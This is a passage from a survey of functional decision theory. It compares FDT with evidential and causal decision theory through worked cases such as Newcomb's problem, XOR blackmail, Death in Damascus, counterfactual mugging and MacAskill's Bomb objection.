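The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this concession undermines the theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he notes that a predictor could rely on a person's past choices, or on nationality if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. He argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve running or representing their algorithm. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it, even though the original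 appeal of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

The objection is weaker when the agent knows which trait the predictor used. If an English agent knows that the predictor considered only her nationality, her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box. She should then take both boxes under EDT as well as FDT, like the philosophy student in Neal's example. The two theories recommend different choices only when she doesn't know which trait she has. If a hidden trait both disposes people to one-box and leads the predictor to fill the box, a functional theorist will treat it like the gene for chewing gum.

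Past choices are harder to classify because the same decision function may have produced them. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case in which Death finds people by looking them up in an appointment book. They say that if the agent thinks the book reliably gives her location, its entry depends on her decision function, even though Death knows nothing about how she reasons. But a forecast based on eye colour can also be reliable. The test must be whether the entry would have been different had her function returned something else, and a record of accuracy does not establish that. The preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs a more general theory of when a forecast depends on an algorithm, and a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

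An agent can at least be uncertain about this. Levinstein and Soares give a general version of their formula in which she calculates the expected utility of each option under every graph she thinks possible, and weights the results by the graphs' probabilities. Suppose a blue-eyed agent gives probability *q* to the predictor's having modelled her reasoning with 99% accuracy. Otherwise the predictor looked at her eyes, expected two boxes, and left box B empty. Her options are then worth:

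- One box: *q* × $990,000
- Two boxes: *q* × $11,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000

One-boxing is better when *q* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. With these payoffs, she needs very little confidence that the forecast depends on her function.

### The dominance argument

The best-known argument for two-boxing does not mention probabilities at all. With the general principle as Yudkowsky states it in his 2010 monograph, it runs:

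1. If box B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
2. If box B is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
3. The agent's choice cannot causally affect whether box B is full.
4. If she prefers one act to another given that some condition holds, and also prefers it given that the condition does not hold, and her choice cannot causally affect the condition, then she should choose that act.
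5. So she should take both boxes.

Functional decision theorists accept the first three premises but reject the fourth, which places a causal restriction on the conditions that an agent may hold fixed. They agree that some restriction is needed. Without one, the student who reasoned that he need not study because he would either pass or fail would have been right. But they would instead require that the condition not depend subjunctively on the agent's decision function. The contents of box B do depend on it in this way, so the agent may not hold them fixed.

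Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance. In FDT's sense, one act dominates another if switching the function's output to it, with the relevant subjunctive dependencies held constant, is sometimes better and never worse. Two-boxing does not dominate in this sense, because switching to it usually empties the box. If an evidential theorist defines dominance by conditioning, then refusing a harmless pleasure "dominates" enjoying it whenever the pleasure is a sign of disease. In their view, calling two-boxing dominant only restates how CDT compares acts.

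This seems right about the argument's logical force, but it applies equally to FDT, whose proponents can't use their own notion of dominance as independent support for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and prefer to compare theories by how much utility their followers tend to get.

Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger objection is that holding the forecast fixed while the act changes means imagining that the agent's body does one thing while her decision function returns another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz replies that causal theorists don't imagine this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they suppose that her decision function also returns "one box" and that the predictor made a mistake.

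Schwarz's reply works when the predictor can make mistakes. It is less convincing when the prediction comes from a perfect copy of the agent's code. The causal theorist must then suppose either that one function gives two outputs for the same input, or that the agent is no longer running the function that the copy ran. The second is at least possible, but it discards the fact that made the copy a good predictor.

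Refuting premise 4 would not settle the matter. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells (2017) reject the causal dominance principle and offer counterexamples to it, but still defend two-boxing. They argue for it instead from a link between rational choice and doing what is actually best. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue first from cases other than Newcomb's problem, because they say intuitions about that problem are too divided to decide between theories. They think that if FDT is accepted on the basis of those other cases, one-boxing should be accepted too.

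### Two readings of "if"

Schwarz also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two suppositions, "if I took only box B" and "if FDT recommended taking only box B". Suppose the predictor is fallible and box B is empty. Schwarz says that if the agent took only that box, she would get an empty box, since nothing she does can affect what is in it. But if FDT had recommended one-boxing, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and filled the box.

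A passage in Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates the slide. They ask what would have happened if Carl, who follows CDT, had taken one box, add in brackets "if CDT were the predictably-one-box sort of decision theory", and say that box B would have been full. That is plausible as a claim about a different CDT, but much less obvious as a claim about Carl taking one box on this occasion.

Schwarz argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares mean the supposition about the act, FDT is a form of CDT. Causal theorists such as Gibbard and Harper already value an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, so the two sides would disagree only about which of these conditionals are true. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to argue that "if I took the empty box, I would find a million in it" can be true. They couldn't argue this from the average winnings of one-boxers, which are not evidence about what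 an English sentence means. Schwarz does allow that when the predictor is highly reliable, the sentence may have a "backtracking" reading, on which one reasons from the act back to what must have led to it.

However, FDT can't always rely on supposing that the agent acts a certain way. An agent may benefit from having a decision function that returns "refuse" when someone threatens her, because a blackmailer who foresees this will not make the threat. She benefits in situations where nobody threatens her, so she has nothing to refuse. Supposing that she refuses cannot describe those situations, because under that supposition she does refuse. Schwarz therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to speak only of what would happen if FDT gave a different output.

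The FDT formula already has this form, since the agent sets only F⟨P,G,x⟩. The objection therefore rules out a natural argument for the formula, but not the formula itself. Functional theorists can't just claim to answer the question "what would happen if I did this?" more accurately than their rivals, so they have to defend asking a different question.

The formula in the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* keeps a trace of the problem:

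U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The sum runs over states of the world *s*, and o[a, s] is the outcome of performing act *a* in state *s*. The probability term concerns the function's output, but the utility term assumes that the agent performs the act. This difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem and the twin case, where the agent does whatever her function returns. When the output may prevent the situation from arising, the formula has to use the utility of what actually happens in each state, as Yudkowsky and Soares's version does.

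Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the causal theorist James Joyce covers FDT as well as CDT, which would give FDT a formal foundation. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximize expected utility, whatever kind of supposition she uses to evaluate acts. But Schwarz points out that Joyce's axioms require the agent to be certain of an act when she supposes it. In the blackmail case, supposing that FDT returns "refuse" makes it unlikely that she ever refuses, so Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies.

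## Cases brought against evidential and causal decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks what would follow if her decision function had a different output. Proponents defend this approach mostly with cases in which evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) seem to lead agents to choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute these errors to the correlations an agent keeps when she imagines an act. They claim that an agent following EDT keeps too many, because conditioning preserves all of them, and that an agent following CDT keeps too few, because an intervention preserves only those that the act causes. An agent following FDT keeps the correlations that run through the output of her decision function.

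In three of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares bring against EDT (the smoking lesion, the cosmic ray problem and XOR blackmail), CDT and FDT agents make the same choice. In Death in Damascus and its variants, which count against CDT, EDT and FDT agents make the same choice. Neither set alone favours FDT over both rivals. Together they do so only if the arguments from both are sound and no improved version of either rival can handle all the cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe problems in which FDT disagrees with both rivals, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but those depend on how an agent treats what she has already seen.

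### The smoking lesion

The best-known case against EDT, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, resembles the chewing-gum problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. She can't observe whether she has the lesion.

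Yudkowsky and Soares model this by relabelling their version of Newcomb's problem, so that smoking is a sure sign of the lesion. Under EDT, the agent compares:

- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

She refrains. Under CDT, her chance of cancer is the same whatever she does, so she smokes and gains $1,000.

Under FDT she also smokes, but the calculation is more complicated. The lesion changes what she wants, so she might be running either of two decision functions, one for an agent who likes smoking and one for an agent who does not. She sets the output of the first. That output controls her act only if she has the lesion, which has probability *p*, and it does not affect whether she has the lesion. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000.

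Evidential theorists reply with the screening argument from the chewing-gum case. Once the agent notices her desire to smoke (the "tickle"), she already believes she has the lesion, so she learns nothing new by lighting a cigarette. Her chance of survival is 1% whether or not she smokes. Smoking then has an expected value of $11,000 and refraining has one of $10,000, so she smokes under EDT too.

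Eells and Richard Jeffrey generalised this tickle defence. On Eells's account, whatever influences a rational agent's choice must do so through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a gap that Skyrms found in the argument. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem starts undecided, and her act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as she grows surer what she will do. At first the evidence is strong, so she leans towards one box. As she grows surer, the evidence weakens until both acts look equally good. She stops at that point, nearly decided on one box, and her act is still partly correlated with the prediction.

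Huttegger proposes letting her go on examining her motives even when the acts look equally good. The correlation then continues to fade, and she ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger accepts that this fails if she believes something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice. David Lewis had objected that decision theory should advise such partly rational agents too. Huttegger answers that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories, even if some agents can't follow them.

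The defence is a problem for evidential theorists who favour one-boxing, because in its full form it applies to the predictor as well as the lesion. An agent following EDT can smoke and also take one box only if the predictor knows something about her decision that she can't learn by introspection. Huttegger's account allows for such a predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make agents choose without knowing their own desires. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the agent's beliefs to be accurate, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do. Yet their abstract lists the problem among those in which FDT does better than EDT. The smoking lesion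 is weak evidence against EDT, and it gives FDT no advantage over CDT.

According to Schwarz's *Posts on: Decision Theory*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects most supposedly realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither theory's advice is obviously wrong. Schwarz defends CDT, but in *On Functional Decision Theory* he agrees with Ahmed and Huw Price that the medical cases would have to be highly unusual to cause trouble for EDT.

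### The cosmic ray problem

Evidential theorists can avoid conditioning on an act of probability zero by saying that nobody is quite certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and change what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares base their next case on this answer.

An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she expects to take the $1. If she takes the $100 instead, a ray has almost certainly struck her, and she has a net loss of $900. Taking the $100 would therefore be bad news, so under EDT she takes the $1, as she expected.

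This happens only if she is already almost certain that she won't choose the $100. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million (an invented figure). Taking $100 looks worse than taking $1 only if the probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, is above about 9.9%. By Bayes's rule, she must then think the probability of choosing the $100 of her own accord is less than about nine in a million, so if she starts out undecided, she takes the $100.

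The case shows that a bad expectation can sustain itself under EDT, but not how a sensible agent would come to have it. An evidential theorist can add that the tickle defence was never meant to cover a cosmic ray, since it acts from outside the agent's beliefs and desires. Still, CDT and FDT agents don't have this weakness, because they hold the chance of a ray fixed and take the $100 whatever they expected to do. The case counts against EDT and supports CDT as much as FDT.

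### XOR blackmail

Self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends it if exactly one of these is true:

- She has no termites and would pay.
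- She has termites and would refuse.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. If it arrives, under EDT she pays, because given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

Compare a homeowner who would pay with one who would refuse, before either knows whether a letter will come. Let *t* be the probability of termites.

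| | Termites (probability *t*) | No termites (probability 1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The payer expects to lose *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000. The refuser expects to lose only *t* × $1,000,000. Being willing to pay does nothing about the termites and only changes when the letter comes. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* also charges the payer $1,000 when there are termites, although no letter reaches her then. The ranking is the same.)

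In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, a stock-trading AI assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. If the AI would pay, its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million. If it would refuse, its expected loss is $0.6 million.

The tickle defence fails here because the letter links the homeowner's act to the termites, however well she knows her own mind. If she already expects to pay, she believes her house is sound, but refusing would still be terrible news because it would mean the house has termites.

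An evidential theorist can defend the verdict by pointing out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The table also counts people who receive no letter, and it is debatable whether someone who has received the letter should take them into account.

Another reply concedes the mistake but attributes it to conditioning on what one has seen, not to conditioning on one's acts. If the homeowner used EDT to choose a policy before any letter came, she would choose to refuse, because at that stage her answer is no evidence about termites. She goes wrong only after conditioning on the letter. Ahmed's doubts about realism might seem to apply here too, but they are a weaker defence, because evidential theorists themselves appeal to equally unrealistic versions of Newcomb's problem.

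The homeowner refuses to pay under both CDT and FDT. She refuses under CDT because paying can't affect the termites, and under FDT because her decision algorithm's output for the input "letter" affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. The case therefore counts against ordinary EDT without favouring FDT over CDT.

### Death in Damascus

The main case against CDT comes from two of its founders, Gibbard and Harper. In it, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and Death finds him there, in the city already written in Death's appointment book.

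In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, and the agent survives only if she is not where the book says. In the figures below, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and dying in Damascus is worth zero.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Under EDT and FDT, the agent stays. Death will be wherever she goes, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1,000.

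Under CDT, her answer keeps changing. Let *s* be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so she prefers to flee. But once she expects to flee, she also expects Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

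James Joyce treats the first calculation as unfinished deliberation. The agent's preference for fleeing is evidence about what she will do, and therefore about where Death will be, so she should take it into account before acting. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, recalculates, and repeats the process until nothing changes. It ends when the two acts have equal value:

(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

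This gives *s* = 0.5005. She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, with each act worth $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which is correct if staying counts as a gain of $1,000 instead of fleeing as a loss.)

Joyce says she may then either stay or flee. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT tells her only what to believe at the end of deliberation, not how to act. On Joyce's view, she may pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo even though she is certain to die there. Causal theorists can answer that if she flees, she would have lived had she stayed.

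### A coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing With Death* (2014), Ahmed sharpened the problem by offering the agent a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, the toss decides whether she stays or flees, and Death can guess the result no better than chance. She then has a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of having to pay for the journey, so buying the coin is worth $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499. Without it she is certain to die. An agent who follows EDT or FDT buys the coin.

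Under CDT, she refuses to buy the coin. Buying it doesn't affect where Death will be, so she evaluates it as an even mixture of staying and fleeing that costs an extra dollar. The average value of staying and fleeing is $499,500 for every value of *s*, so the better of the two is always worth at least that much. Buying the coin is worth only $499,499, so she turns it down to save a dollar, even though it would give her a 50% chance of survival.

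Many causal theorists require that an act be ratifiable. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls an act ratifiable if no other option has a higher causal expected utility as the agent becomes certain of choosing that act. Staying and fleeing both fail this test, and so does buying the coin, because one of the free options always looks at least a dollar better. Schwarz's posts suggest that when no act is ratifiable, the agent should settle into a stable state of indecision, as in Joyce's procedure. Schwarz admits that some problems have no such state, and is unsure what to say about them.

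Ratification explains the agent's indecision but doesn't lead her to buy the coin. According to Schwarz, most causal theorists deny that CDT gets the case wrong. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

They therefore add Death on Olympus, which they think no standard version of CDT can handle. Its payoffs are multiplied by a thousand here to match the scale above. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and in either city the agent gets $1,000,000 if she escapes Death and nothing if she does not. She can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500,000 after the cost of the climb, because she gets to talk with the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1,000. Under EDT and FDT, she climbs. Under CDT she never does, since either city has a higher payoff than Olympus wherever Death is.

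The mountain case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because climbing is worse whatever the state of the world but is correlated with a better result. Anyone who takes two boxes will refuse to climb for the same reason, so the case is unlikely to persuade them. The coin case is better evidence against CDT because refusing the coin seems wrong even to some people who would take two boxes. But neither case favours FDT over EDT, since agents following either theory buy the coin and climb the mountain.

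One of Joyce's examples is awkward for FDT. An agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but makes their hands shake, so they always miss. People without the lesion always hit. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 to an agent following EDT, who therefore does not shoot.

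*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that the story leaves out something FDT needs, since a lesion cannot change what a mathematical function returns. Levinstein and Soares work out a version in which the lesion affects which agents shoot or abstain automatically, and FDT controls the rest. For the agents FDT controls, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so they shoot. Levinstein and Soares concede that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal theorists defend two-boxing in much the same way.

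### Betting on the laws of nature

CDT faces a further problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the past then work like a perfect predictor. Ahmed raised the problem, and Adam Elga gave a formal proof in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022). Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that an agent is confident is true. Let H say that the remote past was such that, according to D, she will now raise her hand. She considers two bets:

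- **The laws:** If she raises her hand, she wins a prize if D is true. If she keeps it down, she wins the same prize if D is false.
- **The past:** She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

It seems she should raise her hand in the first bet, since D is probably true. In the second, a causal theorist will tell her to keep it down, since she can't affect the remote past. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices for all sizes of prize.

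Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for those on the supposition that she keeps it down. Elga assumes that she never supposes something that D rules out. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. If she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false. To prefer raising her hand in the first bet, she needs P↑(D) to be greater than P↓(not D). It follows that:

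P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D) > P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H)

So H must be more probable if she raises her hand. She should therefore raise her hand in the second bet too, if the extra prize in that bet is small enough.

Fusco replies that the agent need not act on the same probabilities in both bets. Learning the prizes changes what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks the laws and the past have determined. In the first bet, she can become confident that she will raise her hand and that H is true. In the second, she can become confident of the opposite. Elga's proof shows that she can't finish with the same probabilities in both cases, but it allows her to start with the same ones. If she faces both bets at once, she has a third problem, in which the prizes are added together. Keeping her hand down is dominant there only if the extra prize for doing so is larger than the prize for betting correctly on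 the laws.

This blocks the step from Elga's proof to the conclusion that CDT is inconsistent, but a difficulty remains. The chain of inequalities already holds for the first bet alone, whatever probabilities the agent ends up with. If she accepts Elga's assumption and prefers to raise her hand, she must treat H as more likely if she raises it, even though H is about the past. Fusco argues that CDT can guide her without settling the related question of whether the past or the laws would have been different had she acted otherwise. Schwarz's posts describe Gallow's (2023) attempt to show that neither would have been different, which Schwarz finds unconvincing.

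The dilemma doesn't support FDT in particular. An agent following EDT raises her hand in both bets without inconsistency, because EDT allows her to treat her act as evidence about the past.

### Does CDT also suppose the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT's failures share a source, which they call impossible interventions. When an agent following CDT imagines paying the XOR blackmailer, she imagines that the letter still came and the house still has termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. In Death in Damascus, she imagines escaping from Death, whose predictions are never wrong. This argument matters because FDT requires agents to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return. If CDT requires something just as bad, this is no special disadvantage for FDT.

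Schwarz denies that CDT does so, since a causal theorist who imagines taking one box also imagines a decision function that returns "one box". He adds that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't use impossible suppositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's theory plausibly doesn't need them. Death in Damascus supports this reply. A mistake by Death would contradict the story, but not logic or mathematics. The causal theorist runs into a contradiction only by also holding constant the facts that guarantee the prediction, such as the deterministic laws together with the whole past.

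The case against CDT doesn't depend on this charge. Suppose Death is right only 99% of the time, so a mistake is unlikely but possible. An agent who stays has a 1% chance of survival, worth $10,000. Fleeing is worth $9,000, and the coin is still worth $499,499. She still refuses the coin under CDT, because the average value of staying and fleeing in her causal hypotheticals is still $499,500.

Her choice seems wrong because she is 99% sure she will die without the coin, yet chooses as if her chances were about even. But a gap between beliefs and hypotheticals can't by itself count against CDT, because FDT also produces one when an agent leaves $1,000 behind although she is almost sure that box B is full.

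## Following the best plan after seeing the evidence

An agent following FDT would take only box B even if the boxes in Newcomb's problem were transparent and she could see the million. Agents following CDT and EDT would take both boxes, and an agent following TDT would also choose differently from the FDT agent in a related case called counterfactual mugging. The FDT agent keeps to the plan that looked best before she saw the evidence, while the others use the evidence to rule out possibilities before they compare their options.

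### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

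Under CDT she keeps the money, because paying can no longer get her anything. Under EDT she keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only leave her $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave without her.

Under FDT, she sets her decision function's output for the input "safely in the city". If the driver is equally likely to misread honest and dishonest promises, her expected losses are:

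- Paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Refusing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

So she pays, as she would under TDT.

The transparent Newcomb problem comes from Drescher's *Good and Real*. The agent can see into both boxes before she chooses, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing two full boxes. The agent sees two full boxes. If she follows CDT or EDT, she takes both, since she knows this gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

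Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In both, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that she will then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these philosophers are reacting to details of the stories, such as the horror of dying in the desert or the wrong of cheating a rescuer, and conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But this doesn't settle which of the two intuitions to give up. Someone who is sure that taking both boxes is right could decide that a purely selfish hitchhiker should keep her $1,000.

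To work out the transparent case under FDT, let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes if she finds box B empty. A separate output of her function controls what she does then. Her options on seeing a full box are worth:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

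One-boxing is better whatever *q* is. (It should be 1, since she gains nothing by leaving $1,000 next to an empty box.)

Seeing a full box doesn't remove the empty one from her calculation. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have found box B empty. (Yudkowsky and Soares garble the total for two-boxing in print. The formula they give at this point also conditions on the box being full, which would reverse the answer, but their calculation does not.)

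### Updateless decision theory

Dai had already proposed this use of evidence in 2009, in the post that became the basis of updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the AI with source code S does not first use its input X to work out which world it is in. It considers what would follow if S returned the output Y on X. The procedure has four steps:

1. The AI starts with a list of programs that its universe might be, and a utility function over the ways they might run. In the simple case, this amounts to a prior probability for each program and a utility for each run.
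2. When it receives X, it looks for every place where one of these programs calls S on X, or calls something whose output is logically tied to that of S. A subroutine that always returns the first bit of S's output would count.
3. For each possible output Y, it assigns probabilities to the ways the programs would run if S returned Y. It needs probabilities because it can't work out all the mathematical consequences.
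4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai leaves step 3 to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" and lists it as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

The AI never lowers the probability of the programs that X rules out. If a program neither calls S on X nor depends on the result in any other way, it adds the same amount to every option, so the AI can ignore it.

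An AI that follows the best plan still learns from evidence in the ordinary way. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Suppose the first ball is red. The AI's output for the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, where four of the nine remaining balls are red. The best output is therefore 4/9, the same probability that conditioning would give.

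### Counterfactual mugging

UDT and conditioning come apart in counterfactual mugging, which Dai also writes as a short program. An AI has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if he foresees that it would have handed over the $100 after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the AI knows all this. With a perfect predictor, its two possible outputs for "heads" have these values by its prior beliefs:

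- Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An AI following UDT pays. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, because paying is better as long as it raises the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

An agent following CDT or EDT keeps the $100, since the coin has already landed and she has nothing to gain by paying. An agent following TDT also keeps it, because the toss doesn't depend on her output. An agent following FDT pays, because she chooses her function's output for the input "heads" without conditioning on the coin having landed heads.

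| Theory | What the agent holds fixed as she compares outputs | On seeing two full boxes | When asked for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | What she has seen, unless it depends on her output | Takes one | Refuses |
| UDT | Her prior beliefs about which programs her world might be | Takes one | Pays |
| FDT | Her prior beliefs about whatever does not depend on her output | Takes one | Pays |

Paying in counterfactual mugging is harder to accept than paying in the hitchhiker's problem. The hitchhiker has received a ride for her $1,000, and a sense of fairness might lead her to pay regardless of her decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who sees the coin land heads pays even though she knows she will never get the prize.

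### Blackmail by an imperfect predictor

Soares and Fallenstein's mechanical blackmail problem shows that an agent following FDT does not always refuse to give in to blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish the information within 24 hours unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

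Under CDT and EDT she pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. This gives a blackmailer who can foresee her choice a reason to target her. Under FDT, she compares the overall outcomes of her decision function returning "pay" or "refuse" when she receives such a letter. If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, someone who would pay loses $1,000 and someone who would refuse never gets a letter, so she refuses.

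Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose she wrongly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing now has an expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is still less than $1,000. An agent holding the letter refuses, even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate is 0.11%, the expected loss is $1,100 and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, at which she would still refuse.)

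The two options are equal at 0.1%, which is the payment divided by the damage. So when the threatened damage is much larger than the payment, FDT protects an agent only against very accurate blackmailers. If someone sent the letters to everyone without predicting anything, the agent would pay.

### The arguments from precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing in the transparent problem with an argument from precommitment:

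1. If agents following CDT or EDT knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to take one.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had done so.
3. So it is rational to take one box.

The first premise is true if the agents can bind themselves before the predictor makes her forecast. Causal theorists reject the second premise because only the early commitment affects the forecast, which is also their reason in the ordinary Newcomb problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may therefore want to bind herself to an act that she will later have reason not to perform. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that our best theory of choice endorses. This preference is a reason to want the second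 premise to be true, but a causal theorist who doesn't share it isn't being inconsistent.

Their other argument, about the value of information, is that an agent following EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. This conflicts with the common view among economists that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. Without the blindfold, the EDT agent will take both boxes if she sees that box B is full, so the predictor will probably leave it empty, and she can expect $11,000. If the blindfold turns the case back into the ordinary Newcomb problem, she will take one box and can expect $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. An agent following FDT takes one box either way, so she has no use for the blindfold.

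This argument is weaker against CDT, since an agent following CDT takes both boxes with or without a blindfold. Evidential theorists can also question the principle, which is plausible when nobody else responds to what the agent knows. Here, the predictor fills the box according to what she expects the agent to do with the information. Similarly, a card player who has seen her opponent's hand may do worse if the opponent knows she has seen it.

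### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case in which following the best plan is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and nothing there if it took Left. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

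Under FDT, MacAskill says, the agent takes Left. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. MacAskill argues that this can't be right:

1. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. (MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.)
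2. In Bomb, the agent is certain that Left will kill her and that Right will cost her $100.
3. Dying is worse for her than losing $100.
4. So she should take Right.
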